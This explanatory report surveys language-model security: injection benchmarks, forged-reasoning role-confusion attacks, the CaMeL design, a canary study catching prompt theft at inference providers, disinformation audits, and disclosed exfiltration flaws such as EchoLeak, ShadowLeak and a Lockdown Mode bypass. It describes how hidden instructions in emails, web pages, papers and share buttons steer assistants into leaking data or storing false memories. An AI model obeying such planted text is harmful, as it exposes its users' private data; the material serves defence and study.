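In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On other tests of coding and computer use, however, it scored between two earlier Anthropic models. The result also applies to Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the versions released in November also share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards.

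Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing two models from one company, because companies publish different kinds of evidence. VentureBeat described what four companies had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a benchmark developed by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade and 129 browser environments of its own. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an internal test of connections to other services. Google divided its safety information on the Gemini 3 models between a model card and a separate report. Meta offered a set of security tools alongside models that anyone can download.

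OpenAI has since dropped its connections test because recent models all do too well on it to be distinguished. This makes sense for a developer looking for remaining weaknesses, but it makes long-term progress harder to follow. A new model's 2% on a difficult test may represent better security than an old model's 0.5% on an easy one. The models also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than three months after Astra's, so the figures in the table already describe an older generation.

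### Training models to rank instructions

Much of the recent improvement has come from training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI taught a model to apply a ranking of roles like the one described earlier. They generated training examples in which a lower-ranking source, such as a tool result, contained an instruction that conflicted with those from a higher-ranking one, such as the user. They trained the model to ignore that instruction but still use any harmless information and follow any harmless request that came with it.

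OpenAI now extends this with GPT-Red. The attacker searches for text that redirects the model, and training then teaches the model to resist that text and still finish the user's task. If the model were trained only to resist, it could learn to avoid anything that resembled an instruction, including the steps of a recipe the user had asked it to follow.

This approach works well against direct attacks, because the model has to detect that a user is contradicting the operator. Only 0.01% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Astra succeeded. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. A program could easily make that many attempts, so a bank would also want to limit how many messages each account can send.

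Indirect attacks can avoid openly contradicting higher-ranked instructions. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, a post from March 2026, OpenAI observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of deception to get people to do something. The earlier example of an email that claims a department head has approved a refund fits this description, and the model can't use a ranking of instructions to check whether the approval is genuine.

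Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### Injection as role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes a reason a trained ranking sometimes fails. A model can apply the rule that users outrank web pages only if it can identify which text came from the user. The probes described earlier suggested that models identify the source of text mainly by its style, so a model may have learned the ranking correctly and still apply it to the wrong text.

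The researchers tested this idea with forged reasoning. Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and they tend to rely on conclusions they have already reached. The researchers planted text that imitated this reasoning in users' messages and tool results. In tests on several models, this approach succeeded on average in 60% of attempts to obtain harmful content and 61% of attempts to make an agent send out private data. Without the forged reasoning, the rates were close to zero. Attacks were more likely to succeed when a probe more strongly identified the planted text as the model's own reasoning, which the researchers could measure before the model began its response.

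That timing means the confusion was already there when the model began to respond. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the confusion caused the failures, but the forged-reasoning attack supports a causal explanation, since changing the style of the text changed the outcome. This account also explains how a model could resist thousands of familiar attacks and then obey an unfamiliar one. Training may have taught it to recognise known attacks without teaching it to rely on the tags.

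Role confusion does not explain every injection. A model could correctly identify the refund request as an email from a stranger and still treat its claim of approval as true.

### Separating untrusted text from actions

David C advises limiting what a successful injection can do. The defences Natanzi and Tang list for agents include granting only the permissions a task needs, running tools in isolation and asking a person to approve important actions.

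CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by deciding what the agent will do before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to pay the invoice in Anna's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program finds Anna's latest email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
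2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts those two details. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against the bank's rules. One rule might require the customer's approval for any payment to an account number taken from an email.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore also labels data with its source, and a rule stops a payment to an account number taken from an email until the customer has checked it.

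On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the user tasks with guaranteed security, while an undefended system completed 84%. The guarantee comes from the software that controls the actions, so it holds even if the quarantined model fails to detect an attack, provided that the software is correct and the bank has written suitable rules. The design also handles poorly those tasks in which the steps depend on what the outside text says, such as "do whatever Anna's email asks".

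CaMeL controls actions and the movement of data, but it doesn't check whether the text shown to the user is true. If a customer asks for a summary of an email, text planted in that email can make the quarantined model write a false one, and rules about payments won't prevent this. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. If the rules require approval too often, customers may start to click "yes" without reading.

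Training can improve how a model handles any text, including misleading summaries, but tests can only estimate how often it will fail. CaMeL's system design can rule out specified actions however an attack is worded, but it reduces usefulness somewhat. A bank could use a well-trained model inside a system like CaMeL, although Natanzi and Tang warn that separate defences rarely combine neatly.

Human approval falls between the two, depending on who enforces it. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and permissions, first without a confirmation policy and then with one (written instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user). The tests measured unintended actions in general, not just those caused by injection.

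| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal, especially with transactions. It helped Astra much less and did not reduce its rate of improper disclosure. A written policy works only when the model follows it. If the bank's payment software blocks every transfer the customer has not approved, it enforces the rule even when the model ignores it.

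### Pitfalls in security experiments

Some of the problems in these tests also affect laboratory work on poisoning and data extraction. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concerned the security of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding software flaws. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common pitfalls and then discussed their disagreements.

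Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. The reviewers' count includes pitfalls they considered likely but could not confirm. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid, so having one doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong, but it does give readers a reason to ask how widely the result applies.

A common pitfall is to test one model and draw conclusions about others. The pretraining results on poisoning may not apply to commercial chatbots, because the models in those experiments were far smaller than some commercial ones.

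A single name can refer to several models. Companies sometimes update their services without changing the name, and users of open models often round the weights to save memory. Evertz and colleagues found that both the version and the rounding affected resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that its figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those published at launch. A researcher who records only "GPT-5.6 Sol" may therefore be unable to repeat a test.

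Test material can also leak into training data. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of a test set to the fine-tuning data, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Published injection attacks could have the same effect if a later model trains on them, because it may recognise those attacks without becoming better at resisting new ones.

Some experiments cut off inputs beyond a set length, which may remove the material under test. Evertz and colleagues calculated that 49% of the flawed pieces of code in their case study were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit, and 29% were longer than 1,024. In an injection test, a cut could remove an instruction near the end of a web page, and the model would then appear to resist an attack that was not in its input.

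The wording of prompts and the scoring of attacks introduce further uncertainty. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour considerably, so a test with one system prompt and one version of an attack may not represent either well. Many researchers also use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can make mistakes. An exact check, such as whether a canary appears in the reply or money leaves an account, avoids those mistakes but misses disguised leaks.

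A model can also get the right answer by relying on an irrelevant feature, such as the dates in the WikiMIA texts. An injection detector could do the same if all the attacks in its test set contained unusual formatting and none of the harmless documents did. Researchers can check for this by testing the detector on harmless text with the same formatting.

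## Measurements of live chatbots and the open web

In the laboratory, researchers choose the model, the data and the attack. Others have tested commercial services from outside, or searched public websites and datasets, to find out what happens in ordinary use. Their conditions are realistic, but they have far less control and usually can't see which part of a service produced a result.

A leak can be hard to recognise from outside. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026), a post from a company that makes tests to tell people from bots, examines whether Google's Gemini service leaks one customer's prompts to another. A model can invent text that looks exactly like a stranger's prompt, so a convincing test needs evidence that the model could not have made up.

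### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, obtained such evidence by planting secrets, called canaries, and waiting for someone to use them. Moore reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that his team sent about two million prompts, each containing a canary, to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. His team put the canaries in prompts to finished models, rather than in the training data as researchers did in memorisation experiments.

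*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists several kinds of canary: keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, server passwords, unique web links and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider. Moore's team controlled the systems where the secrets could be tried, so an attempt to use one showed that someone or something had read that prompt. *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the team could trace each attempt to the prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

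A prompt may pass through several companies, each of which can read all of it. Many apps send prompts to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards them to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers. The provider may pass them on to a reseller or to the model's developer. Encryption protects a prompt between companies, but each company decrypts it on arrival.

Moore's team also mapped about 2,000 of these routes. The requests contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Several hundred routes included a system that the team could not identify. A customer who has read the first company's privacy policy may therefore not know who else receives the prompt.

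### Theft inside three providers

The team found attackers stealing prompts from three inference providers, none of which knew about it until the team told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest theft, the attacker took every request the team sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained about 200 AWS keys.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and attempted to add new users to keep access. Faisal reports that one key, planted on 21 October, was still in use three weeks later. Secrets from two of the providers also turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both.

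Two hundred keys out of two million prompts is 0.01%, but that average would mislead a customer, because the rate was 100% for the team's requests to that provider during those periods. The three providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time. Constantin reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) that Dragos considers it almost certain the attackers copied those too, but nobody can tell from the canaries how many.

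Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore's team inferred that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation of the pattern, not a confirmed cause. If it is right, the copying happened before the provider could apply any rule about storing requests.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. An intruder can still copy prompts in transit even if the provider keeps this promise.

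### Leaks without a break-in

On one marketplace for AI services, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. The Hacker News reports that some sellers obtained prompts without breaking into anything, by listing models cheaply, logging the requests they received and reading them. One seller, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same Mac tested several AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding the traffic.

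A Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The same happened when the prompts went through US companies that resell the laboratory's models.

Moore's report did not name the laboratory. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Dragos identified MiniMax as a company that exposed data from users who had opted out of storage. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the explanation that MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in a log and automatically opened some of them. It has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed.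 It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

A visit to a link is weaker evidence than the use of a password, because a chatbot with web access may open the link to answer the question, and a security program may open it to check for malware. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that test links in prompts to MiniMax models were opened 40 to 130 hours later. That is too late for the chatbot to have opened them to answer the question, but the delay is consistent with either automatic monitoring or someone reading stored prompts.

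In one episode that clearly involved people, someone posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Moore's team sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. The team had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so it concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the provider was MiniMax, however, its log of links would be enough to explain the post, as staff may have found the link there while looking into the team's complaint. Both explanations mean that the link was still stored when it was posted.

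The practice also occurred outside China. One large US provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### Why the model was not the source

The secrets were read by the companies that handled the requests along the route, or by intruders in those companies' computers. No model had to memorise them. A key that a thief used within hours cannot have come from a model trained on it, and some of the stolen requests never reached a model. Nor did anyone have to persuade a chatbot to reveal the secrets, as Serpa and colleagues' agent did with system prompts.

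Several providers have since confirmed ordinary faults. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists a leaked access token at Together AI, a poorly protected server at Phala and a routing error at Novita. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns a subset of the prompts the company received in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that five of the stolen samples contained decoys that security researchers had planted. Refusal training and differential privacy would not have prevented any of these leaks, because both act on the model.

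It is uncertain which three providers were breached. On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model). KBY Technologies notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers are the breached ones. OpenRouter explained in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that some removals were precautions, so not all 125 endpoints were proven to leak data. The company said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems.

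A canary reveals a leak only if someone who reads it acts on it. A thief looking for business plans would have no reason to try an AWS key, and a careful thief might suspect a trap. The three breaches are therefore a minimum for the services Dragos tested, and a service that triggered no alarm may still have leaked. The test also can't establish a breach rate for chatbots in general, because a prompt sent directly to a model's developer passes through fewer companies than one sent through a router.

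### Working passwords in public training data

Secrets can also be found in training data before a model learns from them. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding exposed passwords, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

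These credentials could end up in a model's weights, but Truffle Security did not test whether any had. Developers do not train on every public dataset, and models do not memorise most of their training text word for word. It is also easier for an attacker to download the dataset and search it, as Truffle Security did, than to question a chatbot, so the danger that Ayrey measured exists whether or not anyone trains a model on the data.

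### Hidden instructions in the wild

Moore's route tracing also revealed a possible means of prompt injection. One seller was quietly adding about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. The additions might be harmless, but a seller in that position could insert instructions that neither the customer nor the app's developer would see.

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv with hidden messages asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Some had used white text, which a human reader would not notice.

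In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a commercial version of the same idea. Over 60 days, they had collected more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies had put behind website buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

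Both groups wanted better treatment from an AI system. Their prompts don't resemble the attacks in laboratory tests, which mostly try to steal data or money. The prompts can still do harm, because an assistant that has stored a false recommendation may repeat it in later conversations, long after the user has forgotten the button. A count of hidden instructions is of little use for estimating the risk of theft unless it also separates them by aim.

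These measurements also count attempts whether or not they succeeded. Nikkei did not show that a reviewer's chatbot had obeyed the hidden text, and a current model might well ignore it. A search for suspicious wording can produce false alarms, because articles about prompt injection often quote examples. It will also miss deceptive text that contains no recognisable command, as well as instructions in private emails and shared files, which are the obvious places to attack an office assistant.

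### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

The best-known measurements of poisoning concern the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Some researchers suspect that the sites exist mainly to get those claims into AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in an audit published in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers and rebutted it in about 48%. The rest gave no information either way.

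*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less of a problem. Across four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in coverage "data voids" and argue that they explain the results better than a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

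The two figures are compatible because both depend equally on the choice of questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had already promoted, and a third of its prompts imitated a user who wanted propaganda, so its 33% is not the rate an ordinary reader would encounter. Developers have since updated or replaced the chatbots tested in both audits, so neither audit describes the products of late 2026.

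### Weights or a fetched page

When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, this is training-data poisoning only if the claim came from the model's weights rather than from a page that the software fetched while preparing the answer.

NewsGuard's audit shows how hard it is to separate the effects of poisoned training data from those of web search. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda articles, which suggests that the chatbot had found those articles through a search. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without such a link. Those answers might reflect poisoned training data, but the chatbot might also have read a page without citing it, or gone along with a false assumption in a leading question.

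In a laboratory, researchers can settle whether a model was poisoned by comparing it with one trained on clean data. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can train a clean copy of those companies' chatbots. Outsiders can still make some checks, but each has a weakness.

| Check | If the claim is in the weights | If the chatbot fetched it | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The claim remains | The claim disappears | Some products always search |
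| Take the page down | The claim remains | The claim eventually disappears | Copies may survive on other sites or in a search index |
| Invent a claim after the model's training has ended | The claim cannot appear | The claim can appear | Developers may update a model without announcing it |

Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, in effect carried out the last check in February 2026 by publishing a page on a personal website with invented claims about his own talent for eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating them as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not. A developer could hardly have collected the page, trained a new model on it and released that model in a day, so the two systems almost certainly retrieved the claims from the web.

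The demonstration shows that an attacker can influence some answers without any of the poisoned documents that laboratory experiments required, and without waiting months for the next model. But its subject was an extreme data void, where no other page contradicted the author, so it is not evidence that a single page could change what a chatbot says about a war or a well-known medicine.

A claim that has been online for years is much harder to trace because it may be in both the training data and the search results. Removing the page would correct only the search results. The operator could check its records of which pages the software had placed in the context window, but an outside auditor sees only the answer and any links included with it.

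## Reported incidents and disclosed flaws

Some reports about named products draw on the internal records of the companies that run them, so they can provide information that outside measurements do not. The reports cover three kinds of event. In an accident, data reaches the wrong people without an attack. A disclosed flaw is a weakness that a researcher has demonstrated, usually on test accounts, and reported to the company. In a harmful attack, someone exploits a weakness against real people or a live service. Headline writers tend to call all three "leaks", although a disclosed flaw may never have harmed anyone.

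### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. According to OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, some may also have seen the first message of another user's new conversation. The same fault may have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

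ChatGPT's servers kept some user data in a cache, a temporary store that allowed faster responses, and requests from many users shared the same connections to it. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its data stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the data was of the type the software expected, one user saw another's details. The problem began when OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

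The language model played no part in this, and the people who saw the data had not tried to obtain it.

The 1.2% figure is the share of subscribers whose payment details might have been visible. To see them, another subscriber had to open a misaddressed confirmation email or visit a particular account page during those nine hours, and OpenAI believes very few did. The company could search its logs to identify and notify the affected users, but it could not rule out a few earlier cases.

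OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because of the fault. Digital Trends reported that the outage lasted nearly 12 hours, and when chat histories returned, a few hours were missing. The confidentiality failure therefore also affected availability. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority cited the accident among other concerns when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

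### Secrets that users gave away

In 2023, South Korean media reported three cases in which Samsung employees disclosed company secrets to ChatGPT. All three occurred within about three weeks of the chip division allowing its staff to use the chatbot. In two of them, employees pasted in source code that they wanted help with. In the other, an employee submitted a meeting transcript to have it turned into minutes. Samsung discovered the cases itself and at first limited the length of prompts. In May it banned generative AI tools on company devices.

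The text stopped being confidential as soon as it left Samsung's control, whether or not anyone at OpenAI read it. There is no public evidence that it reached a competitor or appeared in another user's answers. But Samsung had no way to check what had happened to the text already on outside servers, and its ban could only prevent further leaks.

In July 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a box that allowed search engines to list the page. Many conversations were so personal that the users had probably misunderstood the option. The following month, journalists found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in search results. Grok's share button had created pages that search engines could list, without clearly warning users.

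Anyone could find and read these conversations with a search engine. OpenAI withdrew its option within days of the first reports, but this did not remove the copies that others had already made, including one researcher's collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. The software had worked as its designers intended, so a security test would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Flaws that researchers disclosed

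Outside security companies found all the flaws in the table. Each flaw could break confidentiality, and most involved a form of prompt injection.

| Flaw and finder | What could leak | What the attacker needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (Aim Security) | Internal emails, spreadsheets and chats | To send the victim an email | Reported January 2025, fixed by June |
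| Seven flaws in ChatGPT (Tenable) | Memories and chat history | Text on a web page that ChatGPT would read, or a click on a link | First reported December 2024, some still open in November 2025 |
| Hidden outbound channel in ChatGPT (Check Point) | Messages and uploaded files | The victim's use of a malicious prompt or customised version of ChatGPT | Fixed 20 February 2026 |
| Chat-history leak in Grok (Adversa AI) | Name, rough location, subscription level and active chat history | The victim's request to summarise a malicious page | Reported 3 June 2026, still open on 19 August |
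| Cross-account channel in ChatGPT (Check Point) | The conversation and data from connected apps such as Gmail | The victim's use of a malicious prompt or shared conversation | Closed by September 2026 |
| Lockdown Mode bypass in ChatGPT (Check Point) | Chat data | A malicious prompt, customised version of ChatGPT or shared chat | Fixed 18 September 2026 |

### EchoLeak and its relatives

Aim Security spent about three months studying Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. It found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot collect confidential material and send it to the attacker without the victim clicking anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Aim published only after Microsoft had finished.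 Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, considered five months unusually long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the problem being new.

Aim called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of these, a Copilot flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. As with EchoLeak, an email made Copilot gather private data from the victim's inbox, but the data left only after the victim clicked a link, a step EchoLeak did not need. Researchers kept finding new routes after Microsoft closed earlier ones. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned another attack on Copilot, which had extracted a password.

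Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on a standard scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings reflect what the flaw made possible, not actual harm.

The same survey describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not detect the theft. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

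### Tenable's seven ChatGPT flaws

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven weaknesses that could expose a user's past chats and stored memories. In one demonstration, the user only asked ChatGPT an ordinary question, and the attack came from a page ChatGPT found through a web search. An attacker could also plant a false memory that causes further leaks in later conversations, which breaks integrity as well as confidentiality.

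Tenable's count of seven includes both vulnerabilities and attack techniques. One of the seven only hid the attacker's text from the user, so it was useful alongside the others but couldn't steal anything by itself. Another researcher might reasonably have reported the same findings as two or three flaws.

Tenable's published timelines show that some of its reports went unresolved for months. In December 2024, Tenable told OpenAI about a way to bypass ChatGPT's check for unsafe links. Tenable asked for an update six times, and the problem was still unresolved when it published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025). It had no more success with the report behind *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, which concerned planted memories. OpenAI at first kept referring Tenable to its bug-bounty site, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws, although Tenable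 had explained that it could not use the site.

OpenAI responded faster to a flaw that an attacker could exploit when a user clicked a link. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI released a fix to all users by 30 April, but Tenable soon found that the problem remained. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI announced further protections on 11 July, 87 days after the report and three days before Tenable's planned publication date.

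These timelines record only what Tenable saw. OpenAI may have been working on repairs while it was silent, but several of the demonstrations still worked on GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the results do not show whether the current ChatGPT has the same flaws.

### The Grok leak

The researchers who studied EchoLeak waited for a complete repair before publishing, but Adversa AI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, published while its attack on Grok still worked. If a user asked Grok to summarise a page containing the attack, Grok could send the user's personal details and conversation to a stranger's server. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the attack still worked 77 days after Adversa AI told xAI about it. Adversa AI withheld the material needed to carry out the attack and said it wanted to help defenders prepare.

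The attack worked in about 40% of some 20 attempts, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026). With so few attempts, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be enough for an attacker who could get many people to ask Grok to summarise the page.

### Check Point's findings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can run small programs in an isolated environment that is supposed to have no direct connection to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way for data to leave that environment without the user's knowledge. Check Point later also found that environments belonging to different users could exchange data through an internal OpenAI service.

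In Check Point's demonstration of the second flaw, ChatGPT retrieved email data from a victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI has closed this route. The flaw might have exposed a single conversation or years of email, depending on which apps the victim had connected.

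The Lockdown Mode bypass is more troubling in one respect, because it defeated a feature OpenAI built to limit such thefts. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. The company offered it to large organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. It restricts features that connect ChatGPT to the web and other services. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Willison (2026), the mode does not stop injected instructions from reaching the model. It is meant to block the last step of a theft, when the data leaves ChatGPT.

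ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode follows David C's advice to limit what a successful injection can do. But the limits have to cover every route by which data can leave, and Check Point found one that OpenAI had missed, in the feature that previews web pages. In the desktop application, data could leave without a click from the user, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). A week earlier, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a separate fault in the same feature that could let an attacker take over a user's account.

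Both faults were in the software around the model. CaMeL's guarantee depends on similar software being correct, and the Lockdown Mode bypass shows that such software can be faulty in practice.

### Why injection reports usually end in disclosure

Prompt injection can break any of the three security properties, but private data was at risk in every flaw in the table. Willison attributes this to a combination of three features he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. An office assistant often has all three, because its users want it to search their email, read web pages and connect to other services.

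Theft is also easier to demonstrate than a slanted summary, which a company may not accept as a security flaw. The published cases therefore probably overstate theft's share of injection risk.

Some flaws that leak data could also cause other kinds of harm, which an incident report listing only "data leak" would omit. In one of Tenable's demonstrations, ChatGPT added a link to a malicious site at the end of an otherwise ordinary summary. An attacker could have used the Lockdown Mode flaw to display a fake ChatGPT update and trick users into installing malware.

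### Whether anyone misused the flaws

None of the published accounts of these flaws identifies a victim. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it was better placed to check than anyone else, but it did not explain in its statement how it had checked. For the other flaws in the table, "no reported misuse" is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody has published the results of a search for misuse.

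Victims would have little chance of noticing the theft. In several demonstrations, the chatbot answered the user's question normally while it sent out the data. ShadowLeak left no trace on the user's computer, and only OpenAI's records could have revealed it.

Different people can find the same weakness independently. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Check Point it had already identified the cause of the hidden outbound channel. While Tenable was waiting for a reply about ChatGPT's link check, another researcher published a similar way around it. If researchers can independently find the same flaw within months, criminals may find it too.

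### Tay and the search for a poisoning case

The best-known attack on a chatbot's behaviour targeted Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay adapted to what people wrote to it, and users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, then apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users.

Tay's attackers needed only Twitter accounts, and the public noticed the result almost immediately. The attackers compromised the chatbot's integrity, and Microsoft's response made it unavailable. Unlike the researchers who disclosed flaws, the attackers acted against a live service and harmed both it and the people its messages abused.

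Tay is only partly a case of data poisoning, although people often cite it as an early example. Some of its worst messages appeared because users told it to repeat their words, which is closer to direct prompt injection. Others may have come from what it had learned in earlier conversations. Microsoft did not distinguish between these causes in its apology. Tay is also a poor guide to current chatbots, whose weights normally stay fixed while they talk to users.

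No developer of a major chatbot appears to have confirmed that an outsider deliberately poisoned its training data. The Pravda network is the most prominent suspected attempt, but audits of its influence could not separate the effects of training from those of web search. Only a developer could confirm a case, by finding the planted documents in its training data and showing that they changed the model's behaviour.

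The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a backdoor may stay hidden and a developer who discovered one might repair the model and say nothing. Without a confirmed case, though, the argument for taking poisoning seriously still rests on laboratory experiments and on how easily outsiders can alter public data.

### Harm without a clever attack

The thieves Moore's team caught at three AI providers did not need to manipulate a model. The clearest recent harm to chatbot users therefore came from conventional intrusion, while the most inventive prompt injection attacks are known mainly from demonstrations.

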